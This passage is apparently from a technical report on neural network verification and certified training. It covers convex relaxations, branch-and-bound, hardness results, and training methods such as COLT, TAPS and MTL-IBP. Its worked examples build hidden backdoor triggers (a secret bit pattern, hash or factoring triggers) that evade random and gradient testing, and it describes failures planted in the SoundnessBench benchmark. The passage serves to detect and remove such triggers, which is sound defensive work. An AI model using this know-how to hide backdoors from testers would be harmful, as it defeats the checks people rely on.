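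Graphics processors do much of this computation in parallel, and a verifier can save time by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and substituting back only from the output. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that bound propagation with linear relaxations scales to networks with millions of neurons. Large language models are still far larger, and their attention and normalisation layers need their own relaxations.

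### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes improves the bound of 3 in the example, because only the upper lines affect the maximum, and they are already as low as they can be for a ReLU considered alone. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove that a similar limit applies to all methods that replace each nonlinearity, separately, with a convex set. These include the zonotope method DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual method of Kolter and Wong. The best possible method of this kind uses the smallest convex set for every neuron. They also show that, for ReLU and most other common nonlinearities, taking the dual of the original problem before any relaxation gives exactly the same value as this best method.

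Most practical methods only approximate that best value to save time, so the looseness might have come from the approximation. To test this, Salman and colleagues computed the best value by solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

One experiment tested an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. An exact solver, which ran out of time on some images, placed the true error rate under attack between 16% and 34%. The fast method could guarantee only a rate of at most 71%, and the best relaxation lowered this bound to 62%. Most of the looseness therefore comes from treating neurons separately, and a small part comes from the fast method's shortcuts. The bounds were much tighter for a network trained against Kolter and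 Wong's relaxation, where the exact error was 14.5% and the fast method and best relaxation gave 18.3% and 17.2%. The looseness of a relaxation thus depends heavily on the network's weights, which training can change.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangles fail in the example because, at the input (1, 0), they let both neurons exceed their true values at the same time. A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link them. For these two neurons,

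$$z_1+z_2\ \le\ \tfrac12(h_1+h_2)+1 = x_1+1$$

holds for every allowed input. The left side is a convex function of the inputs, so one only has to check the four corners of the input square, and the two sides are equal at each corner. The bound on y is now 2, which is exact.

The difficulty is deciding which neurons to bound jointly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that joint bounds add significant runtime and proposes computing them only for a small subset of neurons chosen by a heuristic.

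Joint constraints can give exact bounds for some functions that triangle relaxations cannot bound exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds that, with a single input, every convex piecewise-linear function has a network for which the triangle relaxation is exact. With two inputs, the relaxation fails on very simple functions. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 for this network, and earlier work had shown that no other ReLU network for the function would make it exact. A constraint that links the ReLU to x₂ gives the correct bound of 1.

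Semidefinite relaxations link all the neurons at once. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the fact that z = max(h, 0) is equivalent to three conditions:

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge h,\qquad z(z-h)=0$$

The third contains products of variables. The relaxation collects all these products in one large matrix. For a real input this matrix would have rank one, but the relaxation requires only that it be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex.

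Geometrically, each number becomes a vector, and its value is the vector's component along a fixed unit vector e. In the example x₁ and x₂ become vectors of length at most 1, and the ReLU conditions let the value of z reach half of h·e + ‖h‖. The bound on y is therefore the maximum of

$$x_1\!\cdot e+\tfrac12\big(\|x_1+x_2\|+\|x_1-x_2\|\big)$$

The squares of the two lengths add up to at most 4, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2. The maximum is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This certifies the network for the limit of 2.5, which neither triangles nor intervals could do. The adversary's state is now about (1.21, 1.21), which is still unreachable but closer to the real states.

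The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of m neurons on d inputs, with random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the triangle bound on the sum of the neurons is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. They also tested both relaxations on an adversarially trained digit classifier with three hidden layers. The semidefinite relaxation certified 82% of the 1,000 test images, and the triangle relaxation certified none. PGD found attacks on 9%, so at most 91% could be robust. But the semidefinite relaxation took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the triangle relaxation, and Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of full semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons.

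Chiu and colleagues try to get some of the benefit of the semidefinite approach without solving the full semidefinite problem. They work with Euclidean balls, the usual shape for perturbations of internal states. Linear methods that bound each neuron separately start from a very loose set, because a box fits such a ball badly. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, added an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, but a weight matrix usually rotates the set, and the new axis-aligned ellipsoid then has to be much larger than the real image. Chiu and colleagues' 2026 method keeps the rotated image itself. It replaces the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that only compares a matrix's diagonal entries with the sizes of its other entries, which makes the bound somewhat looser but much faster to compute.

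On one adversarially trained image classifier, PGD attacks showed that no verifier could certify more than 63.5% of the images. At the same radius, α-CROWN certified 0.5%, the earlier SDP-CROWN 9%, and the new method 39.5%, in about 25 seconds per image. The choice of relaxation therefore determined whether a verifier certified almost none or most of the images that could possibly be certified, though these are small convolutional networks.

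### A limit on every convex set

Joint constraints get past the barrier for single neurons, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that for some networks, no number of them gives exact bounds. In their example, the reachable states at a hidden layer form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| for a state (u₁, u₂), which is at least 1 on every reachable state. But any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0.

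If a value below 1 counts as a failure, any convex set that an adversary searches at this layer will contain a false failure, however the set was computed. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly solves the problem only if the relaxation covers the entire network. If it covers any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, Mao, Zhang and Vechev can separate the two halves of the network with enough layers that copy their input that no joint constraint spans both halves. This result, which they call the universal convex barrier, concerns worst-case networks and does not establish how large the error is in networks that people actually train.

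### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound gets around this barrier by using more than one convex set. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any it can prove safe, and splits the rest again.

In the example with a limit of 2.5, if h₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and the triangle for the second gives y ≤ 2, so this case is safe. If h₁ ≥ 0, the triangle for the second neuron still gives y ≤ 3, which is above the limit. Splitting this case on h₂ produces two cases without unstable neurons, both with a maximum of 2, so three cases are enough to certify the network.

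Koller and colleagues reduce the number of splits by using the noise terms to narrow the range of inputs. The zonotope gave y = 1 + β₁ + β₃/2 + β₄/2, which can reach 2.5 only if β₁, which is x₁, is at least 0.5, so all other inputs are already safe. Repeating the calculation for x₁ between 0.5 and 1 gives the tighter range [−0.5, 2] for both h₁ and h₂, and the new upper bound is y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, or at most 2.4. Because this is below 2.5, the network is certified without any split.

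With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. A hundred such neurons allow about 10³⁰, and even a modest network can have thousands. Verifiers usually compromise by using convex relaxations to speed up an exact search, whose worst-case running time is still exponential (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Better relaxations let the verifier close cases earlier. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer, though each case takes more computation.

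Chiu and colleagues report that, on the same image classifier, branch-and-bound with linear relaxations certified 12.5% of the images and took about 122 seconds per image. With the new relaxation, it certified 49% and took 49 seconds per image. That is practical for verifying a finished network once, but a training adversary would have to recompute the bounds for each training example whenever the weights change, because the old bounds may not hold for the new weights.

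## A worked example of a hidden trigger

A network with 20 input bits is enough to illustrate what an adversary gains from a bounded set of activations and the drawbacks of the bounds. The network below and its later variations were built by hand for this report, unless a source is named.

Someone has hidden a secret 20-bit pattern in the weights. For each bit, a neuron in the first layer computes mᵢ, which is 1 if the bit matches the pattern and 0 if it does not. It does this by copying xᵢ where the pattern has a 1 and computing 1 − xᵢ where the pattern has a 0. A trigger neuron t then adds up the matches:

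$$t=\max\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{20}m_i-19.5,\ 0\Big),\qquad y=g(x)+10\,t$$

Here g(x) is the network's ordinary output. If all 20 bits match, t is 0.5 and the output rises by 5. If 19 or fewer match, t is 0 and the output is just g(x).

### Searching for the trigger and bounding it

A random test finds the pattern with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A tester who runs 100,000 random tests finds it about 9% of the time. Gradient search does no better. If PGD may use fractional bits, the gradient of t is nonzero only in one corner of the cube [0, 1]²⁰, where the mismatches add up to less than 0.5. That corner takes up about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ of the cube's volume.

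An interval pass over the same cube bounds each mᵢ between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 20 and t is at most 0.5. This bound is exact because each mᵢ depends on a different bit. A computer could also try all million or so patterns of 20 bits. With 200 bits there would be about 10⁶⁰ patterns, but the interval pass would need only ten times as many additions as with 20.

The bound also lets training change the trigger's outgoing weight, v, which starts at 10. The gradient of the output with respect to v is t, which is 0 on ordinary data, so the training loss does not change v. The weights and offset that feed the trigger neuron get no gradient either, because a ReLU that is off passes none back. But the upper bound on y contains the term v × 0.5, so its gradient with respect to v is 0.5.

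The trigger neuron's offset and incoming weights get a larger gradient than v does. Raising the offset, or any of the 20 incoming weights, by a small amount raises the bound on y by 10 times that amount. Suppose training lowers the bound by gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 and keeps the first layer fixed. Each step lowers the largest possible input to the trigger neuron by about 21 × 0.01 = 0.21. This input starts at 0.5, so after three steps it is negative and the neuron is off for every input in the cube. If training could change only v, removing the trigger's effect would take about 20,000 steps.

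This works even if nobody knows the pattern. In this toy, the pattern is easy to recover because the worst state in the box has every mᵢ equal to 1, and the first-layer weights show which bits produce that state. If the network hashed its input before comparing it with the pattern, the adversary could still select the matching state, but finding an input that produces it would be hard.

### Hidden failures in trained networks

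Trained networks can also contain failures that gradient attacks miss. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted such failures to test verification software. They chose a random change within the allowed radius for each of a set of inputs and trained the network to misclassify the changed inputs, while using adversarial training to make it resist attacks everywhere else.

A large error at the planted point made it easier for attacks to find, so Zhou and colleagues capped the error. Training against only the newest attack undid the resistance to earlier ones, so they kept a window of recent attacks and trained against all of them. They then discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 in 26 networks. These failures are closer to known inputs than the RSA trigger would be. Because the researchers planted them, the failures are not evidence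 that ordinary training produces hidden triggers.

A sound method can have an unsound implementation. SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In a 2023 competition, Marabou had reported every instance of a vision transformer benchmark as verified, and the organisers later traced this to a problem with an external solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance has a counterexample, so any report that an instance is safe is probably due to a bug. A training adversary that relied on a faulty bound could miss the trigger it was meant to cover.

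### A trigger that no input can set off

Now suppose that a trigger requires the same bit x to be both 1 and 0. One neuron in an earlier layer computes a = x, another computes b = 1 − x, and the trigger is

$$t=\max(a+b-1.5,\ 0)$$

The sum a + b is always 1, so t is always 0. Intervals give a and b a range of 0 to 1 each, so they allow a sum of 2 and a t of 0.5, the same bound as for the real trigger. Back-substitution replaces a with x and b with 1 − x, so the x cancels and the bound shows that t is always 0. Intervals would show this too if the network added x and 1 − x within one layer, because the combined weight on x would be zero. They give a false alarm here because the network stores a and b separately before adding them.

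Back-substitution also raises false alarms. In the two-neuron network used earlier to compare relaxations, it wrongly flags a trigger that requires z₁ + z₂ to exceed 2.5. The semidefinite relaxation clears that trigger but would wrongly flag one with a threshold of 2.2.

For some triggers, nobody knows whether any input activates them. One example is a trigger that activates only on a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Let h₁ to h₅₁₂ be the bits of the hash as the network computes them, and let the trigger be t = max(0.5 − Σhⱼ, 0). Each bit is 0 for some texts, so any sound box must allow each bit to be 0, and therefore allows all of them to be 0 at once. The upper bound on t is then at least 0.5, whether or not a text with an all-zero hash exists.

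Factoring works the same way. A network could multiply two numbers from its prompt, both greater than 1, and compare the product with a stored number bit by bit. If the stored number is RSA-2048, some prompt can activate the trigger. If it is a prime of the same length, no prompt can, as a standard primality test would quickly show. The box doesn't distinguish between these cases, because each bit can match on its own in both.

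With a sound bound, we therefore assume that a trigger can fire until someone proves it can't. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* applies the same burden of proof. Its overseer starts out uncertain about the model and is supposed to stay uncertain unless the model is transparent enough to check.

### Why no fast method clears every impossible trigger

It is very unlikely that any relaxation is both quick to compute and tight enough to rule out every impossible trigger. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP, and few computer scientists expect that.

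Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn each clause into a small piece of network that computes

$$1-\max(0,\ 1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three terms, and "not C" has the value 1 − C. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum is n only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

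This argument fails if inputs can lie strictly between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, even in a formula that has no solution. Katz and colleagues added a component to the network to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it doesn't exclude any of them. They repaired the proof, as did a later version of *Reluplex*. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

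Their one-layer construction converts neatly into a trigger. For a formula with n variables, the network computes a score:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x_i-\tfrac12\big|-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\max(0,\ 1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1, and each unsatisfied clause lowers S, so S reaches n/2 only at a solution.

If the formula has no solution and each clause uses three different variables, S is at most n/2 − 1. Rounding every variable to 0 or 1 leaves some clause with no true term. Let D be the total distance that this clause's three variables moved in rounding. Before rounding, the clause's terms added up to D, so the clause lowers S by at least 1 − D. The fractional variables lower S by at least D, which brings the total reduction to at least 1. The trigger t = max(S − n/2 + ½, 0) therefore reaches ½ if the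 formula has a solution and is always 0 if it has none.

A fast, sound method that ruled out every impossible trigger would also solve 3-SAT quickly. One would build this network for a formula and run the method, which would rule out the trigger exactly when the formula has no solution.

The practical relaxations fail here. When every variable is ½, the triangle relaxation allows each pair of ReLUs to add up to ½ instead of 0, and every clause already counts as satisfied, so the relaxed score is n/2 for every formula.

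| What the trigger waits for | True maximum of t | Interval bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret 20-bit pattern | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One bit being both 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z₁ + z₂ above 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A solution to a formula that has one | 0.5 | n/2 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A solution to a formula that has none | 0 | n/2 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accepting an approximate answer does not help. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. If no input can activate the trigger, the maximum is 0, so even a bound guaranteed to be within a factor of 1,000 would have to equal 0 and thus prove that the trigger cannot fire.

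The input does not need to be long either. Froese and colleagues take a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. They encode this question in a network with only k inputs and one hidden layer. With ten colours, the network's maximum output is 55 if such a group exists and at most 54 if not, so a threshold of 54.5 would turn the network into a trigger.

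All of this concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which branch-and-bound could in principle split into 2³⁰⁰ cases. Most of the ReLUs never needed splitting, so they could still prove several properties, for example that one network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Nobody knows whether a hidden trigger in a large trained model would be more like the aircraft networks or 3-SAT.

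### When a false alarm does damage

Training can remove an impossible trigger even if nobody knows it is impossible. Lowering the offset of the trigger neuron in the formula network eventually switches the neuron off, and if the formula has no solution, the network's outputs on real inputs stay the same. The false alarm only wastes some computation, so NP-completeness matters less for training a network than for certifying one that somebody else has trained.

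Training away a false alarm does damage when the neurons that cause it are also useful. Suppose a driving network distinguishes two types of road, with a = x and b = 1 − x as before, and its steering output is 3a + 2b. The output is 3 on one road and 2 on the other, both below the limit of 4. Intervals allow both neurons to be fully on at once, so they give a bound of 5. Scaling both weights to bring the bound down to 4 reduces the outputs to 2.4 and 1.6. With 100 road types and one neuron for each, the 100 outputs would have to add up to at most 4, an average of at most 0.04.

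The loss of signal is avoidable in this case. The network could compute 2 + x instead, with the same outputs, and interval bounds would then give the exact maximum of 3. But the gradient of the bound pushes both outgoing weights down and does not move the network toward this form. Back-substitution gives 3 without any change to the network.

Training against the bound can also do harm when the flagged state is reachable. The 20-bit trigger network also works as a password check, and if the jump of 5 unlocks an account for the right user, the training removes a feature that somebody wanted. Ordinary training data would not protect that feature unless it included the password. Improving the relaxation cannot fix this, because an input does reach the state, and whether that input is a password or a trigger depends only on the specification.

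The examples easily meet Christiano's requirement about the adversary, because one interval pass finds the bad state in every trigger above. His other requirement is that the model can easily behave acceptably on everything the adversary may choose. This holds for the 20-bit trigger and for the impossible ones, where switching off one neuron is enough. With 100 road types, this second requirement fails for intervals but holds for back-substitution.

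A model used to check factorisations is a harder case, because it needs the neuron that recognises the factors of RSA-2048. Training should remove only the connection from that neuron to the bad behavior. In the 20-bit network, that connection is the outgoing weight, which has a gradient of 0.5, while the neuron's offset has a gradient of 10. Training against the bound would therefore disable the neuron long before it removed the connection, unless the training data contained enough correct factorisations of other numbers to keep the neuron working.

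## Training against the bounded set

A developer can turn a relaxation into a training loss in two ways. The first is to compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole set and train the network to lower that bound. The second is to have an adversary search the set for an internal state from which the network fails, then train the network to behave correctly from that state. The second is closer to the idea of an adversary that chooses activations, but the search can miss the worst state, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the loss is low over the whole set.

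Almost all the evidence comes from small image classifiers, in a field called certified training. The set begins as a box around a training image. Each pixel may change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε = 2/255 allows a change of two brightness levels out of 255. The usual tests are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Researchers compare methods mainly by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer.

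### Lowering an upper bound

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. For an image whose correct class is y, a verifier computes an upper bound dᵢ on how far the score of each wrong class i can exceed the score of class y anywhere in the set. Training then minimises

$$\overline{L}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{d_i}\Big)$$

The training loss is the standard cross-entropy loss, with an upper bound dᵢ in place of the actual difference between the score of each wrong class i and the score of the correct class. The loss grows with every difference, so using upper bounds makes it at least as large as the loss on any allowed image. If every dᵢ is negative, no allowed change to the image can alter the network's answer.

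Kolter and Wong compute these bounds from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. Finding the tightest bound means solving a linear program with a variable for every neuron, and doing this for each image and each wrong class at every training step would take far too long. But any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound, though not always the tightest, so they choose the dual variables by a fixed rule instead of running a solver. Evaluating the dual then amounts to running a second network that uses the original weights in reverse order, much like the backward pass that computes gradients.

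The two-neuron network used earlier to compare relaxations is small enough to follow by hand. Its output is y = z₁ + z₂, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2. The second network bounds y as follows:

1. Start with a weight of 1 on y and pass it back through the output layer. This puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and on z₂.
2. Pass each weight back through its ReLU. A neuron that is always off blocks the weight, a neuron that is always on leaves it unchanged, and an unstable neuron multiplies it by u/(u − l). Both weights become ½.
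3. For each unstable neuron with a positive weight, add that weight times −l to the bound. Each neuron adds ½ × 2 = 1, which makes 2 in total.
4. Pass the weights back through the first layer. The weight on x₁ is ½ + ½ = 1, and the weight on x₂ is ½ − ½ = 0.
5. Add the most that the inputs can contribute, which is 1. The bound is 3.

Back-substitution also gave 3 because it does the same arithmetic. The slope is a free choice for negative weights, and Kolter and Wong use u/(u − l) there too, which makes the backward pass linear.

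Every step is differentiable, including the calculation of the limits l and u, so gradient descent can lower the bound. Calculating l and u takes most of the computation because it needs one pass for each input dimension and one for each unstable neuron. Kolter and Wong warn that if these limits are too loose, the adversary has too much freedom to choose activations in later layers that no input produces.

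The MNIST experiments used ε = 0.1. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 1.07% of the test images, PGD raised its error to 82%, and the bound could not rule out an error of 100%. After training against the bound, the error was 1.80% on unmodified images and 4.1% under PGD, and no attack within the allowed region could raise it above 5.8%. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor, two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training. Accuracy fell more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the error on unmodified images rose from 9.4% to 21.7%.

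### Training with intervals

Interval bound propagation needs no backward pass to compute its bounds. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained networks with intervals and zonotopes in 2018, and later that year Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain intervals could outperform tighter relaxations if one trained carefully. (The likely reasons have to do with how easily gradient descent can lower each kind of bound.)

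One change Gowal and colleagues make is to merge the last linear layer with the comparison between classes, so that the verifier bounds the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct class has the score 3z and a wrong class has the score 2z, where z lies between 0 and 1. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, the wrong class appears to win by up to 2. If it bounds the difference, it gets 2z − 3z = −z, which is never positive.

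They also enlarge the region gradually, which they found necessary. Training starts with ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, and ε then rises slowly to its target. The final ε can be larger than the one used for testing. On MNIST, for example, they trained a network at ε = 0.2 and tested it at 0.1.

At the same time, they shift weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss:

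$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+(1-\kappa)\,\overline{L}$$

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½, so the network first learns the task and then learns to keep its bounds small. Some later researchers kept κ fixed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) restored the gradual change and searched widely for good settings. Interval training then did substantially better than earlier papers had reported. With the best settings, the network also spent more time training on the ordinary loss than usual.

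Interval training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with a faster successor to Kolter and Wong's method. Interval training also reduced the best verified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 78% to 68%.

Gowal and colleagues then trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on 64-by-64-pixel versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255 they could certify about 6% of the images, compared with 0.1% for a constant classifier. But the network's error on unperturbed images was 84%, compared with 49% for the same network without robust training.

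### Searching the set layer by layer

Balunović and Vechev's *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020) introduced a method in which the adversary searches for a bad internal state. They call it convex layerwise adversarial training, or COLT. It trains a network of k layers in stages:

1. PGD searches the box around each training image, and training updates all the layers. This stage is ordinary adversarial training.
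2. The developer freezes the first layer. For each image, a verifier computes a zonotope that contains every activation the first layer can produce from the box. PGD searches the zonotope for an activation that causes a high loss when it runs through the remaining layers, and training updates layers 2 to k.
3. The developer freezes the second layer as well. The verifier carries the zonotope through both frozen layers, PGD searches the new zonotope, and training updates layers 3 to k.
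4. The process continues until only the last layer can still change.

PGD searches each zonotope by varying its noise terms. A zonotope's bounds become invalid if the weights that determine it change, so training freezes those weights during each stage. The zonotope for a given image therefore remains sound until the stage ends.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% ordinary accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent work. Later methods have overtaken COLT, but its results showed that searching a relaxation could produce a network that was more accurate and easier to certify than those then produced by training against a bound.

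In the 20-bit trigger network from the worked example, the search's success depends on the choice of layer. The sound set after the first layer contains the state in which all 20 bits match, but the trigger neuron passes back a gradient only in a tiny corner of the set, so a search at this layer is as hopeless as a search over the inputs. One layer later, the set allows the trigger neuron's output t to reach 0.5. The network's output rises by 10 for each unit of t, so the search directly reaches the bad state.

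By then COLT has frozen the trigger neuron, so training can change only the weights after it. Training gradually removes the neuron's connection to the bad behavior but leaves the neuron intact, which is what a model that checks factorisations needs. However, COLT's published results are about image perturbations, not hidden triggers.

Freezing also prevents the early layers from learning from failures that the adversary finds in later stages. If the early layers produce a loose set, the later layers have to behave well on all of it, including many unreachable states.

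### Training both halves together

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS, which splits the network into an early part and a late part and avoids the freezing by training both at once. For each image, IBP propagates the input region through the early part to get a box of activations. PGD then searches this box for states on which the late part fails.

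TAPS runs a separate search for each wrong class. A single search for the highest total loss can end at a state that the network classifies correctly, even when the box contains another state that it misclassifies. TAPS then puts the largest score difference found for each class into the same cross-entropy formula that IBP training uses.

Updating the late part is straightforward, because the states that PGD found serve as its inputs. The early part is harder. Its weights determine the limits of the box, so training needs to know how the chosen state would move if those limits moved, and PGD does not supply a usable derivative. Mao and colleagues define one. For a coordinate with lower limit a, upper limit b and chosen value v, the derivative with respect to the lower limit is

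$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial a}=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{v-a}{0.5\,(b-a)}\Big)$$

When the lower limit moves, a value at that limit moves by the same amount, a value a quarter of the way up moves half as much, and a value in the upper half doesn't move. The rule for the upper limit is the mirror image. Counting only values exactly at a limit would be simpler, but a tiny change in the box could then switch the gradient on or off.

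The early part therefore learns to produce tighter boxes, and the late part learns to behave well on the unreachable states the boxes still contain. In the trigger network, with the cut just after the trigger neuron, the search would pick the upper limit of t, and the full gradient would pass to the trigger neuron's weights. TAPS would so disable the neuron much as interval training does, whereas COLT would leave it unchanged.

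### Smaller boxes and blended losses

SABR uses PGD to search the input region of radius ε for an adversarial image, then uses IBP to propagate a small box of radius τ around that image through the whole network. PGD stays far enough from the edge of the region for the box to fit inside it. This is ordinary IBP training when τ equals ε, and it becomes adversarial training as τ shrinks to zero.

In the two-neuron network, the true maximum of y is 2 and the interval bound is 4. With τ = 0.25, PGD can move each input by up to 0.75 and finds an output of 1.5. Intervals around any such point give an upper bound of 2.5, which is much closer to the true maximum. The bound is still above the maximum here, but this isn't guaranteed, because the worst input may lie outside the small box and SABR's loss doesn't account for inputs there.

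De Palma, Bunel and colleagues described a family of such compromises in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024). Let d_PGD be the score differences that a PGD attack finds and d_IBP the interval bounds on those differences. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the bounds. CC-IBP blends the differences and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes two losses and blends those:

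$$L_{\text{CC}}=\ell\big((1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,d_{\text{IBP}}\big),\qquad L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(d_{\text{PGD}})+\alpha\,\ell(d_{\text{IBP}})$$

Because the cross-entropy loss ℓ is convex, the CC-IBP loss is never larger than the MTL-IBP loss for the same α. The gap can be large when the bound is loose. Suppose there are two classes, PGD finds a difference of −2, the interval bound is 10, and α is 0.01. The CC-IBP loss is then 0.14 and the MTL-IBP loss is 0.23. Lowering the interval bound slightly reduces the MTL-IBP loss about seven and a half times as much as the CC-IBP loss. MTL-IBP therefore keeps training the network to lower a loose bound even when the blended difference already favours the correct class.

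The best α can be very small. AD-CERT, a 2026 method by Melis and colleagues, has the same form as MTL-IBP and gives the interval term a weight α of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet, though it uses 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. As they lowered α on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy kept rising. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply once the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

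AD-CERT differs in its PGD term. Melis and colleagues first adversarially train a teacher network, then train a second network so that its outputs on attacked images match the teacher's outputs on the unaltered ones. The teacher's probabilities for all the classes give the second network a finite target, whereas the usual loss always rewards a larger margin for the correct class.

### Why a search loses the guarantee

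Let L_true be the worst loss on any real input in the region, L_set the worst loss on any state in the relaxation, and L_search the loss that PGD finds in the relaxation. Then

$$L_{\text{true}}\le L_{\text{set}},\qquad L_{\text{search}}\le L_{\text{set}}$$

but L_search can be above or below L_true. The relaxation contains unreachable states, which push the estimate up, and PGD can miss the worst state, which pushes it down. If the two errors are about equal, they cancel, and the network trains against a loss close to the true one.

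TAPS relies on this. In one experiment on small convolutional networks, Mao and colleagues found that IBP always overestimated the worst-case loss. SABR's average error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

But cancellation on average doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image. Gowal and colleagues describe an MNIST network on which 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points found no error for a picture of an eight, while an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two. PGD can fail in the same way when it searches inside a relaxation.

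The cancellation doesn't help with a hidden trigger. PGD is most likely to miss states that no gradient leads to, and no gradient leads to the 20-bit trigger at the first layer. Training may therefore leave the trigger intact even if the relaxation contains the bad state and the average loss is accurate. A bound on the whole set avoids this problem, but it has to penalise unreachable states too.

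### Certifying the finished network

A network trained by search or with a blended loss therefore needs a separate verifier after training. Melis and colleagues begin with attacks, since a successful attack shows that an image can't be certified. If none succeeds, they try intervals, CROWN, α-CROWN and branch-and-bound in that order, moving to the next, slower method only if the previous one fails. They spend at most 1,000 seconds on each image and count any still undecided as uncertified.

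The verifier can certify a network only if the network was trained to be certifiable. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods using the same software, verifier and network design. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network resisted strong attacks on 72% of the test images at ε = 2/255, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit. The MTL-IBP network, which received a small amount of interval training, resisted attacks on 68% of the test images, and the verifier certified 64%.

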